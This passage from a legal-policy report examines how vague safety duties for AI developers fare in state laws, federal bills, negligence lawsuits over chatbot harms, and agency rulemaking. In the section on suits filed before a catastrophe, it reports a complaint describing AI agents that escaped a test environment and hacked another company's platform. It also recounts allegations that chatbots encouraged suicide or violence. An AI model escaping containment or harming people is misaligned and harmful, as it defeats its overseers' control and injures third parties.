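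Colorado's law still has many open-ended terms. A business must provide human review "to the extent commercially reasonable," and a developer's documentation must be "reasonably understandable." The law defines "materially influence" as being more than a trivial factor and affecting the outcome, and the attorney general may define it further. Legislators were evidently willing to keep the word "reasonable" for smaller duties. A business that misjudges one of these duties has usually failed to explain or reconsider a decision, and the attorney general must normally give it 60 days to fix the problem.

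### What the numbers settle

California and New York now use the same main thresholds. Comparing these thresholds with New York's original version shows which questions legislators answered with a number.

| Question | RAISE Act, December 2025 | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing, or distilled from such a model | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
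| Which companies have the most duties? | Those spending over $5 million on computing for one model and $100 million in total | Those with annual revenue over $500 million |
| How large a harm? | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| How likely? | "Unreasonable risk" | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
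| What follows? | The developer may not deploy the model | The developer must describe how it manages the risk and report incidents |

The numbers in the surviving laws all determine which models and companies the laws cover or which harms count, and none sets a level of safety. In Hand formula terms, the laws set a minimum for L (the size of the harm), leave P (its probability) open and don't mention B (the burden of precautions).

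Oddly, the injury threshold can exclude a model with more expected injuries than one that meets it. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring 60 people in a single incident, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of injuring 40, with little property damage in either case. The expected number of injuries is 0.06 for the first model and 4 for the second. Only the first can pose a catastrophic risk under these laws, since 40 injuries is below the threshold however likely they are. Whether it does depends on whether 1 in 1,000 is "material," and neither law gives a figure.

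Misjudging a "material" risk has milder consequences for a company than misjudging an "unreasonable" one would have had. In New York, a company that misjudged an unreasonable risk would have released a model illegally, with a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A company that misjudges a material risk now has an incomplete framework or report. The maximum penalty for that in California is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company in the top tier. In New York, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

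The amended New York law covers more harms than the original because its casualty threshold fell from 100 people to 50, but it requires less when such a harm is likely. The amendment also dropped the original's coverage of models distilled from frontier models, leaving the same gap that Curl identified in California's definition.

### The federal drafts

Congress may replace these state laws before courts have interpreted them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they followed it with the FRONTIER Act, which is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. A *Section-by-Section Summary*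 (2026) from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a new Illinois audit law as the kind of statute the bill would override.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, keeps the familiar figures of 10^26 operations, 50 casualties and $1 billion, as well as the phrase "foreseeable and material risk." But it goes further than the state laws by setting a safety benchmark. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verifier to assess whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both.

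That resembles the Hand formula, but read literally, the bill's definition allows more danger from more useful models, even when reducing that danger would be cheap. Suppose a model has $50 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected harm from catastrophes, and a $1 million safeguard would cut that harm to $1 billion. Under the Hand formula, a developer that omits the safeguard is negligent, because $1 million is far less than the $9 billion of harm it would prevent. Under the bill's definition, the model is acceptable without the safeguard, because its $50 billion in benefits already exceeds the $10 billion in expected harm.

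The definition also doesn't specify the probabilities. The bill leaves that to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and rules for licensing verifiers. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate to ensure acceptable levels of mitigation. Two licensed verifiers could therefore use different methods and reach different conclusions about the same model.

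The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." Any catastrophic risk that exists today is arguably present, so the word "imminent" may not limit the Secretary to a narrower set of risks. A developer could ask a court to read the term more narrowly, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, possibly before the court ruled.

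The Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, only Congress can bring those models under the law. In a statement from his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte says the bill will give developers "clear rules of the road." That phrase fits the filing deadlines and revenue tiers but doesn't describe the safety benchmark well.

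The duty of care may return in a bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks," as Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The government could block the release of some models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. Negotiators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer is taking "reasonable steps" to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

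No bill text had appeared by mid-September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the main dispute as who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted the most powerful models tested at the national laboratories. It is easier to agree on a duty of care than on who checks compliance, so a final bill could well include the duty with little detail on how it would be checked.

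### Whether legislators meant to be vague

SB 1047 doesn't meet the test for deliberate ambiguity, which is whether legislators deleted or rejected a workable definition. Its early text defined a "positive safety determination", but nobody knew how to rule out that a model had a hazardous capability, so removing the term made the bill only a little less clear. "Reasonable care" was arguably an improvement, since it at least had a body of case law.

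The abolition of the Frontier Model Division is more suggestive of a bargain. Wiener kept an open duty but removed the specialized office that would have helped to define it, and Anthropic, a prominent critic, then gave the bill cautious support. However, Calvin says the office was dropped because stakeholders worried about excessive overhead. Anthropic also had plenty of reasons to soften its position besides the wording of the duty, since the same package removed the threat of perjury charges and narrowed the penalties.

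New York's original law didn't explain "unreasonable," although it had figures for casualties, damage, computing and spending, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Leaving only the disputed point vague may have been deliberate or unavoidable, since nobody could have measured the probability of a critical harm from a new model. Without a rejected amendment or contradictory statements from supporters, the evidence doesn't favor either explanation. The same difficulty in measuring probability makes the vagueness of "foreseeable and material risk" mostly unavoidable in the laws that survive.

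Colorado's SB 24-205 offers the best evidence that legislators left a law ambiguous on purpose, since they chose none of the many existing definitions of fairness. However, the law also allowed the attorney general to write rules, so legislators may just have wanted someone else to make a technical decision. The FRONTIER Act delegates explicitly, naming an official and setting deadlines.

### Why open terms didn't prevent a fight

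These bills met more political conflict than one would expect if open terms helped avoid it. Three legislatures passed bills with open duties, which became law in two of those states. The open wording probably didn't win many votes, at least in California. The state Senate passed SB 1047 in May 2024, before "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance," and the bill's final 29 votes in the Senate were eight more than it needed.

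The theory that an open term helps a coalition form assumes that each side prefers some reading of the term to having no law, but many developers may prefer no law to any reading. Suppose a company values having no duty at 0, a lenient reading at −2 and a strict reading at −10, and sees a 30 percent chance that a court will choose the strict one. The open duty is worth 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × (−2) = −4.4 to the company, so it will lobby against the bill and, if it loses, for repeal. It would rather have a statute that adopts the lenient reading, which it values at −2. The laws in California and New York now come close to such a statute.

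Undefined terms also postpone the decision about what they mean until a case reaches court, and none of these duties lasted that long. Governors therefore had more influence than judges. Newsom vetoed his state's bill, Hochul made her signature conditional, and Polis began revising his state's law as soon as he had signed it. An undefined term lets two groups of legislators each expect to win in court, but it does little to persuade a governor who hears from companies about the cost of complying before any court rules.

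The record doesn't show that legislators dropped the broad safety duties because they were vague. If that had been the reason, one would expect them to have kept the precise requirements. But New York also dropped an annual independent audit, whistleblower protections and the coverage of distilled models, and it cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. Colorado dropped its impact assessments. A company may object to paying for an audit even if it knows exactly what the audit involves. This favors a simpler explanation, that industry opposed any expensive duty and found vagueness a respectable objection to the open-ended ones.

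That explanation is incomplete too. New York added some precise requirements as it removed others, including 24-hour reports of the most dangerous incidents and a fee to cover the regulator's costs. Developers evidently lost some arguments, or accepted duties whose cost they could predict. A vague duty can also cost more, because a cautious company prepares for the strict reading even when it expects the lenient one. The two explanations therefore overlap, and it isn't possible to fully separate them from the bills' texts alone.

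Federal pressure probably mattered in 2026. In December 2025 the president criticized Colorado's law in an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and by March the White House was urging Congress to override them. State legislators might have seen little point in defending a duty they expected the federal government to abolish. But federal pressure can't explain the veto of SB 1047, which came before the 2024 presidential election.

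The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have all built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But the three cases are not independent. Once California had enacted SB 53, New York could spare companies a second set of rules by copying it, whatever its legislators thought of "unreasonable risk." The similarity of the three laws therefore doesn't show that each state rejected a broad safety duty on its merits, because one state may have made the choice and the others followed.

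The bills now in Congress could provide better evidence of how much developers object to vagueness. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to hire a verifier is expensive but fairly definite, while the Senate's duty of care might be cheap or ruinous depending on its interpretation. Vagueness is probably a large part of what developers object to if they accept the verifier requirement but fight the duty of care, and probably isn't if they fight both equally hard. The comparison will be imperfect because each proposal would also override state laws, and developers may accept a lot in exchange for that.

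## How courts decide what reasonable care required

With the broad duties gone from the laws of California, New York and Colorado, a dispute over how careful an AI developer should have been will usually reach court as an ordinary negligence suit. The injured person, or plaintiff, has to prove four things: that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking too little care, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury led to losses that money can compensate. Courts work out what "reasonable care" means almost entirely in decisions about breach. But a case can fail on any of the other three points without the court deciding what the developer should have done.

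### Whether the developer owed a duty

Judges decide whether a duty exists, usually before any jury hears evidence. Under the standard American summary of tort law, which *Operational Agency* cites, anyone who puts others at risk of physical injury must take reasonable care. But people don't normally have to protect strangers from other people's crimes, and a developer can argue that this exception covers misuse of its model.

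OpenAI is making that argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman is suing the company in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If the judge agrees, the case will end without evidence about what safeguards a careful company would have had.

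### What a jury would learn about breach

Zane Shamblin died by suicide at 23. According to a summary of the complaint by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), his family alleges that he started using ChatGPT for homework help and that, after an upgrade to the GPT-4o model, it encouraged him to withdraw from other people. To decide whether OpenAI breached its duty, a jury would have to determine what a careful company would have done about such a user. Such a company might have ended the conversations, alerted a human reviewer, or delayed the upgrade until it had tested how the model behaved over months of use.

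The best evidence would probably come from the company's own files. Each side can demand documents from the other before trial, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that these demands can cover design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments. A memo in which the company rated a danger as serious but postponed the fix would be especially damaging, because it would show that the company foresaw the harm and knew of a precaution.

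Expert witnesses would then testify about precautions that the company declined to take. Such testimony is harder to support for a language model than for a car. An engineer can crash-test a car with a different fuel tank, but an expert who claims that different training would have prevented a particular reply would have to retrain the model to prove it, and the new model would also behave differently on many unrelated subjects. An added safeguard, such as a filter that detects talk of self-harm, is much easier to test because the expert can run it on the saved conversations. Courts may therefore clarify what filters a developer needs well before they clarify how it should train a model.

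The jury could also hear about published standards. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that voluntary standards, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, can already carry legal weight in this way. Finally, each side would present evidence of what rival developers were doing at the time.

### Industry custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

The leading case on whether a company can defend itself by showing that its rivals do the same thing also involves tugs and barges. In March 1928, two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio broadcasts had forecast the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. The tugs' owner could say that most tug companies didn't supply receivers.

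The appeals court held in 1932 that this was no excuse. Judge Learned Hand, who later wrote the formula for negligence, said that a whole industry might have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices," and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. *Catastrophic Liability* describes the reasoning as a comparison of the cost of a working radio with the cost of the lost cargo.

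The court could easily reject the custom because receivers were cheap, reliable and commercially available, and one tug line already supplied them. The trial judge had even found that almost all coastal tugs had radios, so the owner might have lost under a test based purely on custom. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it had failed to adopt an inexpensive, effective safeguard that a rival already used. If no developer has a reliable safeguard against some danger, a plaintiff would have to argue that the company should have invented one or withheld the model.

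In practice, a developer may still meet the standard of reasonable care by taking the same precautions as its rivals. Jurors who can't judge a technical precaution are likely to rely on what other companies do. In medical malpractice cases, courts have traditionally let doctors' customary practice largely define the standard of care, and AI developers could ask for the same treatment. But medical custom comes from a very large number of practitioners, whereas a handful of competing companies set the custom in frontier AI. If each of five companies skips a test because the other four skip it, the test never becomes customary, even if it costs little. *The T.J. Hooper* allows a court to find a whole industry negligent, but only if a judge or jury is confident enough to reject the industry's custom.

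### When breaking a statute counts as negligence

A plaintiff can sometimes avoid the argument over reasonable care by showing that the defendant broke a statute. Lawyers call this negligence per se. If a driver going 60 mph in a 35 mph zone hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian doesn't have to prove what speed a careful driver would have chosen, because the speed limit sets the standard. In California, breaking the law creates a rebuttable presumption of negligence if the violation caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, to the kind of person it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done.

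*The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that four of the eight cases discussed in a court filing rely on this theory. Plaintiffs have to use statutes that legislators wrote with people in mind, which can be hard to apply to chatbots. For example, California makes it a crime to "deliberately" aid or encourage a suicide, but it isn't obvious who acted deliberately when a chatbot produced the words.

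Some statutes would also leave the level of care open. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that this was practicing medicine without a license. A licensing law determines who may treat patients, but not how fast to reduce a drug. If the parents won on that ground, developers would learn that some advice is prohibited, but not how accurate the rest has to be.

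A disclosure law has even less direct effect. According to Winston & Strawn's *Winston's AI Monthly Recap* (2025), SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to cover its use of national, international and industry best practices. Suppose a developer publishes nothing and its model then helps somebody shut down a hospital's computers. The developer has broken the law, but publishing the framework probably wouldn't have prevented the attack, so the violation didn't cause the injury.

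The published framework is more useful as evidence, because a plaintiff can use it to show the jury which dangers the company had identified and what it had said it would do about them. SB 53 also requires the company to follow its framework, so a plaintiff might argue that any departure from it is negligence per se. Accepting that argument would impose a stricter legal duty on companies with stricter frameworks and reward rivals that had promised little. A court could avoid this result by treating the framework as evidence of reasonable care instead of as its definition.

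### Causation and damages

Even a clearly careless developer may escape liability, because the plaintiff usually has to show that proper care would, more likely than not, have prevented the injury. Suppose a $1 million monitoring tool would stop 40 percent of a type of attack that is expected to cause $100 million of harm. Leaving it out is negligent under the Hand formula, because the tool costs less than the $40 million of harm it would prevent. But there is only a 40 percent chance that it would have prevented any particular victim's injury, so without further evidence about the individual attacks, every victim loses. Some courts relax this requirement for patients whose doctors deprived them of a chance of recovery, but they rarely do so in other cases.

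Responsibility also becomes harder to trace when AI systems act through other AI systems. In an example from *Operational Agency*, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user's instruction was harmless, and the developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool. Nuclear law is stricter. According to *Catastrophic Liability*, nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if they failed to take adequate security measures, and the paper would apply the same principle to AI developers whose models are misused.

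Damages are rarely the obstacle in a negligence case when somebody has died. They could be after a catastrophe, because the losses might far exceed what the developer could pay. Lawyers would then have little reason to spend years proving breach.

### Where the chatbot suits stand

No injury suit against a chatbot developer appears to have reached a verdict by the start of December 2026. The most informative ruling came in May 2025, in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. The company, whose chatbots play fictional characters, argued that the First Amendment bars liability for harmful speech, according to slides in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Judge Anne Conway rejected nearly all the defendants' requests to dismiss the case, according to the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that supported Garcia.

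At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The ruling meant that Garcia could win if she proved them, but it did not determine what precautions the company should have taken. Character.AI later settled, as Stan (2026) notes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. The settlement created no precedent, and it ended the case before a judge or jury had to decide what careful design would have been.

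Conway also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product, at least where she was complaining about its design and not about the ideas in its conversations. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable however careful it was. *Product Liability and Safety* describes courts moving in the same direction, asking whether a particular feature works like something that product law already covers, without ruling on software as a whole. Plaintiffs usually claim both strict liability and negligence. For example, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists the two separately for both defective design and failure to warn. If plaintiffs win on strict liability alone, they will be compensated without a court defining reasonable care.

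The largest group of cases is in San Francisco, where a court ordered the coordination of twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In August, the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. A federal judge has refused to dismiss or pause a related suit over two deaths, on the procedural ground that the state cases won't resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

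Courts can act quickly when the danger is specific. In April 2026, a woman asked a San Francisco judge to keep her ex-boyfriend off ChatGPT because she feared he would use it to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. Within a week, the judge ordered the company to keep it suspended until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order covered only that account and gave no guidance on when a developer should suspend a user without a court order.

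Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. That charge depends on whether the product was as safe as the company said, and a developer could avoid it by promising less. The nine courts don't bind one another, so they could reach different conclusions about the same product.

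The social media litigation gives some idea of how long courts may take. The lead case in California's coordinated proceeding dates from 2022, and the judge ruled on the companies' objections to the complaints in October 2023, as the caption of Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023) shows. A California jury found against social media companies in March 2026, the same month as a verdict in New Mexico, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). At that pace, the Shamblin family's suit, filed in November 2025, would reach a verdict in 2029 or early 2030. Juries don't normally explain their verdicts, though, and only appeals courts produce rulings that other courts have to follow.

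### Before a first catastrophe

Chatbot injuries are common enough to produce dozens of lawsuits, so case law on them will probably accumulate, though slowly. Those rulings may not help much with catastrophic risks. A developer couldn't use a ruling on how to respond to a suicidal teenager to work out how thoroughly to test whether its model can help somebody make a biological weapon. Nobody can sue for damages over such a weapon until it injures someone.

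A court can sometimes order a company to change its conduct before severe harm occurs, and four nonprofits are seeking such an order in California. In November 2026, they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the companies' own statements as evidence that they foresee such harm, including an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly." It also cites a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company's platform.

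This evidence does more to show that harm was foreseeable than to show which precautions were reasonable. The nonprofits argue that no reliable method exists for controlling these systems. If they are right, the only reasonable precaution may be to stop building more capable ones, and a trial judge is unlikely to order that based on the word "unfair." Private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they lost money or property, so the court may never reach the question of care. Government agencies don't have to show such a loss, and the Federal Trade Commission has used a similarly broad law to bring many data security cases.

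### When a term is too vague to enforce

A company can also challenge a law in court as too vague before anyone accuses it of carelessness. Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, a law is void for vagueness if it either doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it prohibits or has so few standards that officials can enforce it arbitrarily.

How strictly a court applies this test depends on the law. The Supreme Court explained why in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), when it upheld an ordinance requiring shops to have a license to sell items marketed for use with illegal drugs. Courts are less strict with economic regulation because they expect businesses to study the law before acting, and businesses may be able to ask the regulator what it means. Courts also tolerate more vagueness when the penalties are civil. They are strictest when a law might restrict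 speech, since people who are unsure what is legal may say nothing.

Courts usually reject claims that the word "reasonable" makes a law too vague. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to criminal antitrust law, observing that people's fates often depend on how well they estimate a matter of degree. But in *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), it struck down a wartime ban on "unjust or unreasonable" prices. One explanation is that judges had long experience deciding which restraints on trade were unreasonable, but no comparable experience with prices. Courts have applied the duty of reasonable care for centuries, so a vagueness challenge to the phrase alone would probably fail, even though AI developers can learn little from those cases about what to do.

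### xAI's challenge to Colorado's law

The developer xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, brought such a challenge under both parts of the constitutional test on April 9, 2026, when it asked a federal court to block Colorado's SB 24-205. The company said the law did not adequately define several terms, including "algorithmic discrimination," "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "reasonable care," according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, and Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026) quotes xAI's argument that its "vagueness invites arbitrary enforcement."

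"Reasonable care" was probably the hardest term to challenge as vague. "Algorithmic discrimination" was easier to challenge because the law covered unlawful differences in "impact" as well as treatment, without specifying how large a difference had to be or how to measure it. The state could answer that the law had only civil penalties and that the attorney general could clarify it through rules, both of which favor the looser test.

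xAI also argued that the law would force it to change what Grok says, in violation of the First Amendment. If a court accepted that, it would have reason to apply the stricter vagueness test as well. But Mealey's quotes a description of the law by the National Association of Attorneys General, which says that it affects predictive systems that make decisions and not generative ones like ChatGPT. xAI would have had to show that Grok's ordinary conversations were at stake.

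The Justice Department joined the case on April 24 with a claim based only on the Equal Protection Clause, not on vagueness. It argued that the law compelled discrimination by making companies correct unintended statistical differences between groups, and authorized discrimination by exempting systems used to increase diversity. A precise law could have the same defects. If Colorado had set an exact limit on the difference in approval rates between groups, xAI's vagueness claim would have been much weaker and the department's claim arguably stronger, because the law would have compelled companies to meet a numerical target.

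No judge ruled on either claim before Colorado repealed the law in May. On April 27, a magistrate judge granted a joint request from xAI, the Justice Department and the attorney general to pause the case. xAI would request an injunction or file an amended complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or a new law, according to HR Dive (2026). The state could not penalize violations that occurred up to 14 days after the court ruled on an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

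LawFuel describes the suit as still technically active after the repeal. It says the pause on enforcement extends to the replacement law, SB 26-189, and xAI's request is now due after the state finishes writing rules. But the new law removes many of the provisions that xAI attacked, and *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, says this may make some or all of the claims moot. If the vagueness claim is moot, the court won't decide whether "reasonable care" was too vague when applied to an AI developer.

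## How agencies turn a broad duty into requirements

An agency can explain what a duty of reasonable care requires before anyone gets hurt, while a court can't rule on it until somebody sues. The agency can write a binding rule, publish guidance on how it reads the law, or take action against individual companies, from which others can infer what it expects.

| Tool | Speed | Legal force | Notice to companies |
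|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | Usually a year or more | Binds every company it covers, if the agency had the power to make it | Companies can read it before it applies |
| Guidance | Sometimes a few months | Binds no company, though courts may find it persuasive | Companies can read it in advance, but the agency can easily withdraw it |
| Enforcement case | Months for a settlement, years for a trial | Binds only the company involved | That company learns the details after it has acted, and others have to infer them |

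Binding rules are slow because a US agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments before finalizing it. Most final federal rules then take effect at least 30 days after publication, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). If a rule takes 18 months and a developer releases a model every four months, the developer will release four more models before the rule applies. An agency can issue guidance faster, but a company that follows it has no guarantee that a court will agree with the agency.

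### Deference after *Loper Bright*

An agency's reading of a law matters less if judges are free to ignore it. For four decades, federal courts followed the *Chevron* framework, named after a 1984 case, which required them to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they thought another reading was better.

The framework ended with a dispute over who pays for observers on herring boats. A federal law allowed the government to put observers on fishing boats, and specified who paid for them in some fisheries but not in the Atlantic herring fishery. The agency required herring boats to pay up to $710 a day, which it estimated could cut their annual returns by up to 20 percent. Two appeals courts deferred to the agency. In June 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to find the best reading of a statute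 themselves. The Court reasoned that an ambiguity doesn't prove that Congress wanted the agency to decide, since the ambiguity may be an accident, or Congress may have been unable to answer the question.

Judges may still consider an agency's view. Under an older test that the Supreme Court kept, they give that view more weight if it is thorough, well reasoned, and consistent with the agency's earlier positions. The Court also recognized that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, either by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable." A judge then checks that the agency has stayed within its powers and explained its decision, but doesn't choose the policy.

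Whether a term is ambiguous or vague therefore affects who decides what it means. A federal court will choose between two possible meanings of a phrase, but if Congress tells an agency to require "reasonable" testing, the agency has room to choose the tests.

The word "reasonable" probably doesn't have this effect in every law that contains it. The Court's examples are statutes that direct an agency to act, including one that tells the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate power plants if it finds regulation "appropriate and necessary." A law might instead require developers to take reasonable care and give an agency only the power to sue them. Such a law doesn't clearly let the agency define reasonable care, so a judge could treat the agency's view as advice. The FRONTIER Act would put its new Under Secretary in a stronger position, because it orders that official to write minimum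 requirements for safety frameworks.

*Loper Bright* interprets the federal Administrative Procedure Act, so state courts don't have to follow it when they review state agencies. California's courts treat a regulation much like a statute if the legislature gave the agency power to write it, but they give an agency's interpretation of a statute only as much weight as the circumstances justify. New York's courts tend to defer to an agency on questions that need its expertise, but not on questions of plain statutory reading. Florida's voters amended the state constitution in 2018 to forbid judges from deferring at all. Courts in one state could therefore uphold a definition of a "material" risk that courts in another state would reject.

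### "Unreasonable risk" and the asbestos ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a chemical if there was a "reasonable basis to conclude" that it presented an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. Congress didn't define "unreasonable risk," so EPA had to decide which risks qualified. The act also required EPA to use the "least burdensome requirements" that would give adequate protection, and required courts to strike down any rule that lacked "substantial evidence," a harder test than most federal rules face.

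EPA tried to use this power against asbestos, a fireproof mineral whose dust causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. It announced its interest in 1979, had a panel review more than a hundred studies, and concluded in 1986 that the risk was unreasonable. In 1989, it issued a rule banning almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives were discounted as economists discount future money. At 148 lives, the ban would cost about $3 million to $5.4 million per life saved.

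Asbestos companies challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In 1991, the court sent most of the rule back to EPA. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (Smith 1991), it objected that the agency had compared only two scenarios, no new regulation and no asbestos manufacturing. The court said EPA should have started with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and worked out the costs and benefits of each stricter option, up to a ban.

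If better ventilation would have saved 120 of the 148 lives for $100 million, a ban costing $450 million would have saved 28 more for an extra $350 million. That is $12.5 million for each additional life, about four times the ban's average cost per life. And if the risk remaining after ventilation was acceptable, the ban would have been illegal no matter how many lives it saved, because a milder measure was enough.

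Smith also criticized EPA's calculations. The agency counted only the lives saved by 2000, although asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, and then relied on the uncounted lives to defend the most expensive parts of the ban. Banning asbestos pipe, for example, would save about three people at $43 million to $76 million each. EPA had also declined to consider the dangers of substitutes, some of them known carcinogens, and had waited until after the hearings to disclose a method it used to estimate people's exposure.

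This case is weaker evidence against open terms than it looks. The court agreed that EPA could use the act against a danger that spanned many industries, and it never held that asbestos was safe. The ban failed largely because "least burdensome" required EPA to analyze every milder option, and because Congress had told judges to examine the evidence closely. A ban based on a numerical risk limit could have failed for the same reasons if Congress had attached the same conditions.

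Because of the defeat, EPA didn't try to ban another chemical under the act's original text, and people long regarded the act as a dead letter (Rothschild, 2024).

### What Congress changed in 2016

Congress amended the act in 2016. EPA must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors," and must include the risk to people who are especially exposed or susceptible, such as workers and children. It considers costs later, when it chooses among possible restrictions, and no longer has to choose the least burdensome one. In Hand formula terms, EPA now decides whether a risk is unreasonable by looking at the probability (P) and size (L) of the harm, whereas the original act also let the burden of precautions (B) influence that decision.

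The amendment still doesn't specify how much risk is unreasonable, but EPA has developed benchmarks. For cancer, it generally regards an added lifetime risk above 1 in 10,000 as a sign of unreasonable risk to workers, and uses a stricter benchmark of 1 in a million for consumers. It treats these numbers as guides, so a chemical whose risk exceeds one isn't automatically restricted.

In March 2024, 35 years after its first asbestos ban, EPA banned chrysotile, the only type still imported into the United States. Some chlorine manufacturers have up to 12 years to stop using it. Opponents again challenged the ban in the Fifth Circuit. In mid-2025, EPA told the court it would reconsider the ban, then dropped that plan within weeks. That September, it proposed to judge each use of a chemical separately instead of making one finding for the chemical as a whole. At the start of 2026, the act's fiftieth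 year, the asbestos ban was still in litigation and EPA was revising how it identifies an unreasonable risk.

An agency applying the same term to AI models would have much less information. Toxicologists can estimate a worker's chance of cancer from earlier workers who fell ill and from animal experiments. Without comparable data on AI, an agency could choose a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 and still be unable to tell which models exceeded it. Removing cost from the risk finding would also matter less if the agency couldn't estimate the risk.

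### "Unfair" data security

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave meaning to an even broader term, "unfair" business practices, mostly without writing rules. Federal law bans these practices and, since 1994, has defined them as those that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. The definition doesn't mention computers. Congress requires extra hearings and findings for FTC rules about unfair practices, which makes the rules unusually slow to write, so in the 2000s the agency began taking action against companies with poor data security one at a time.

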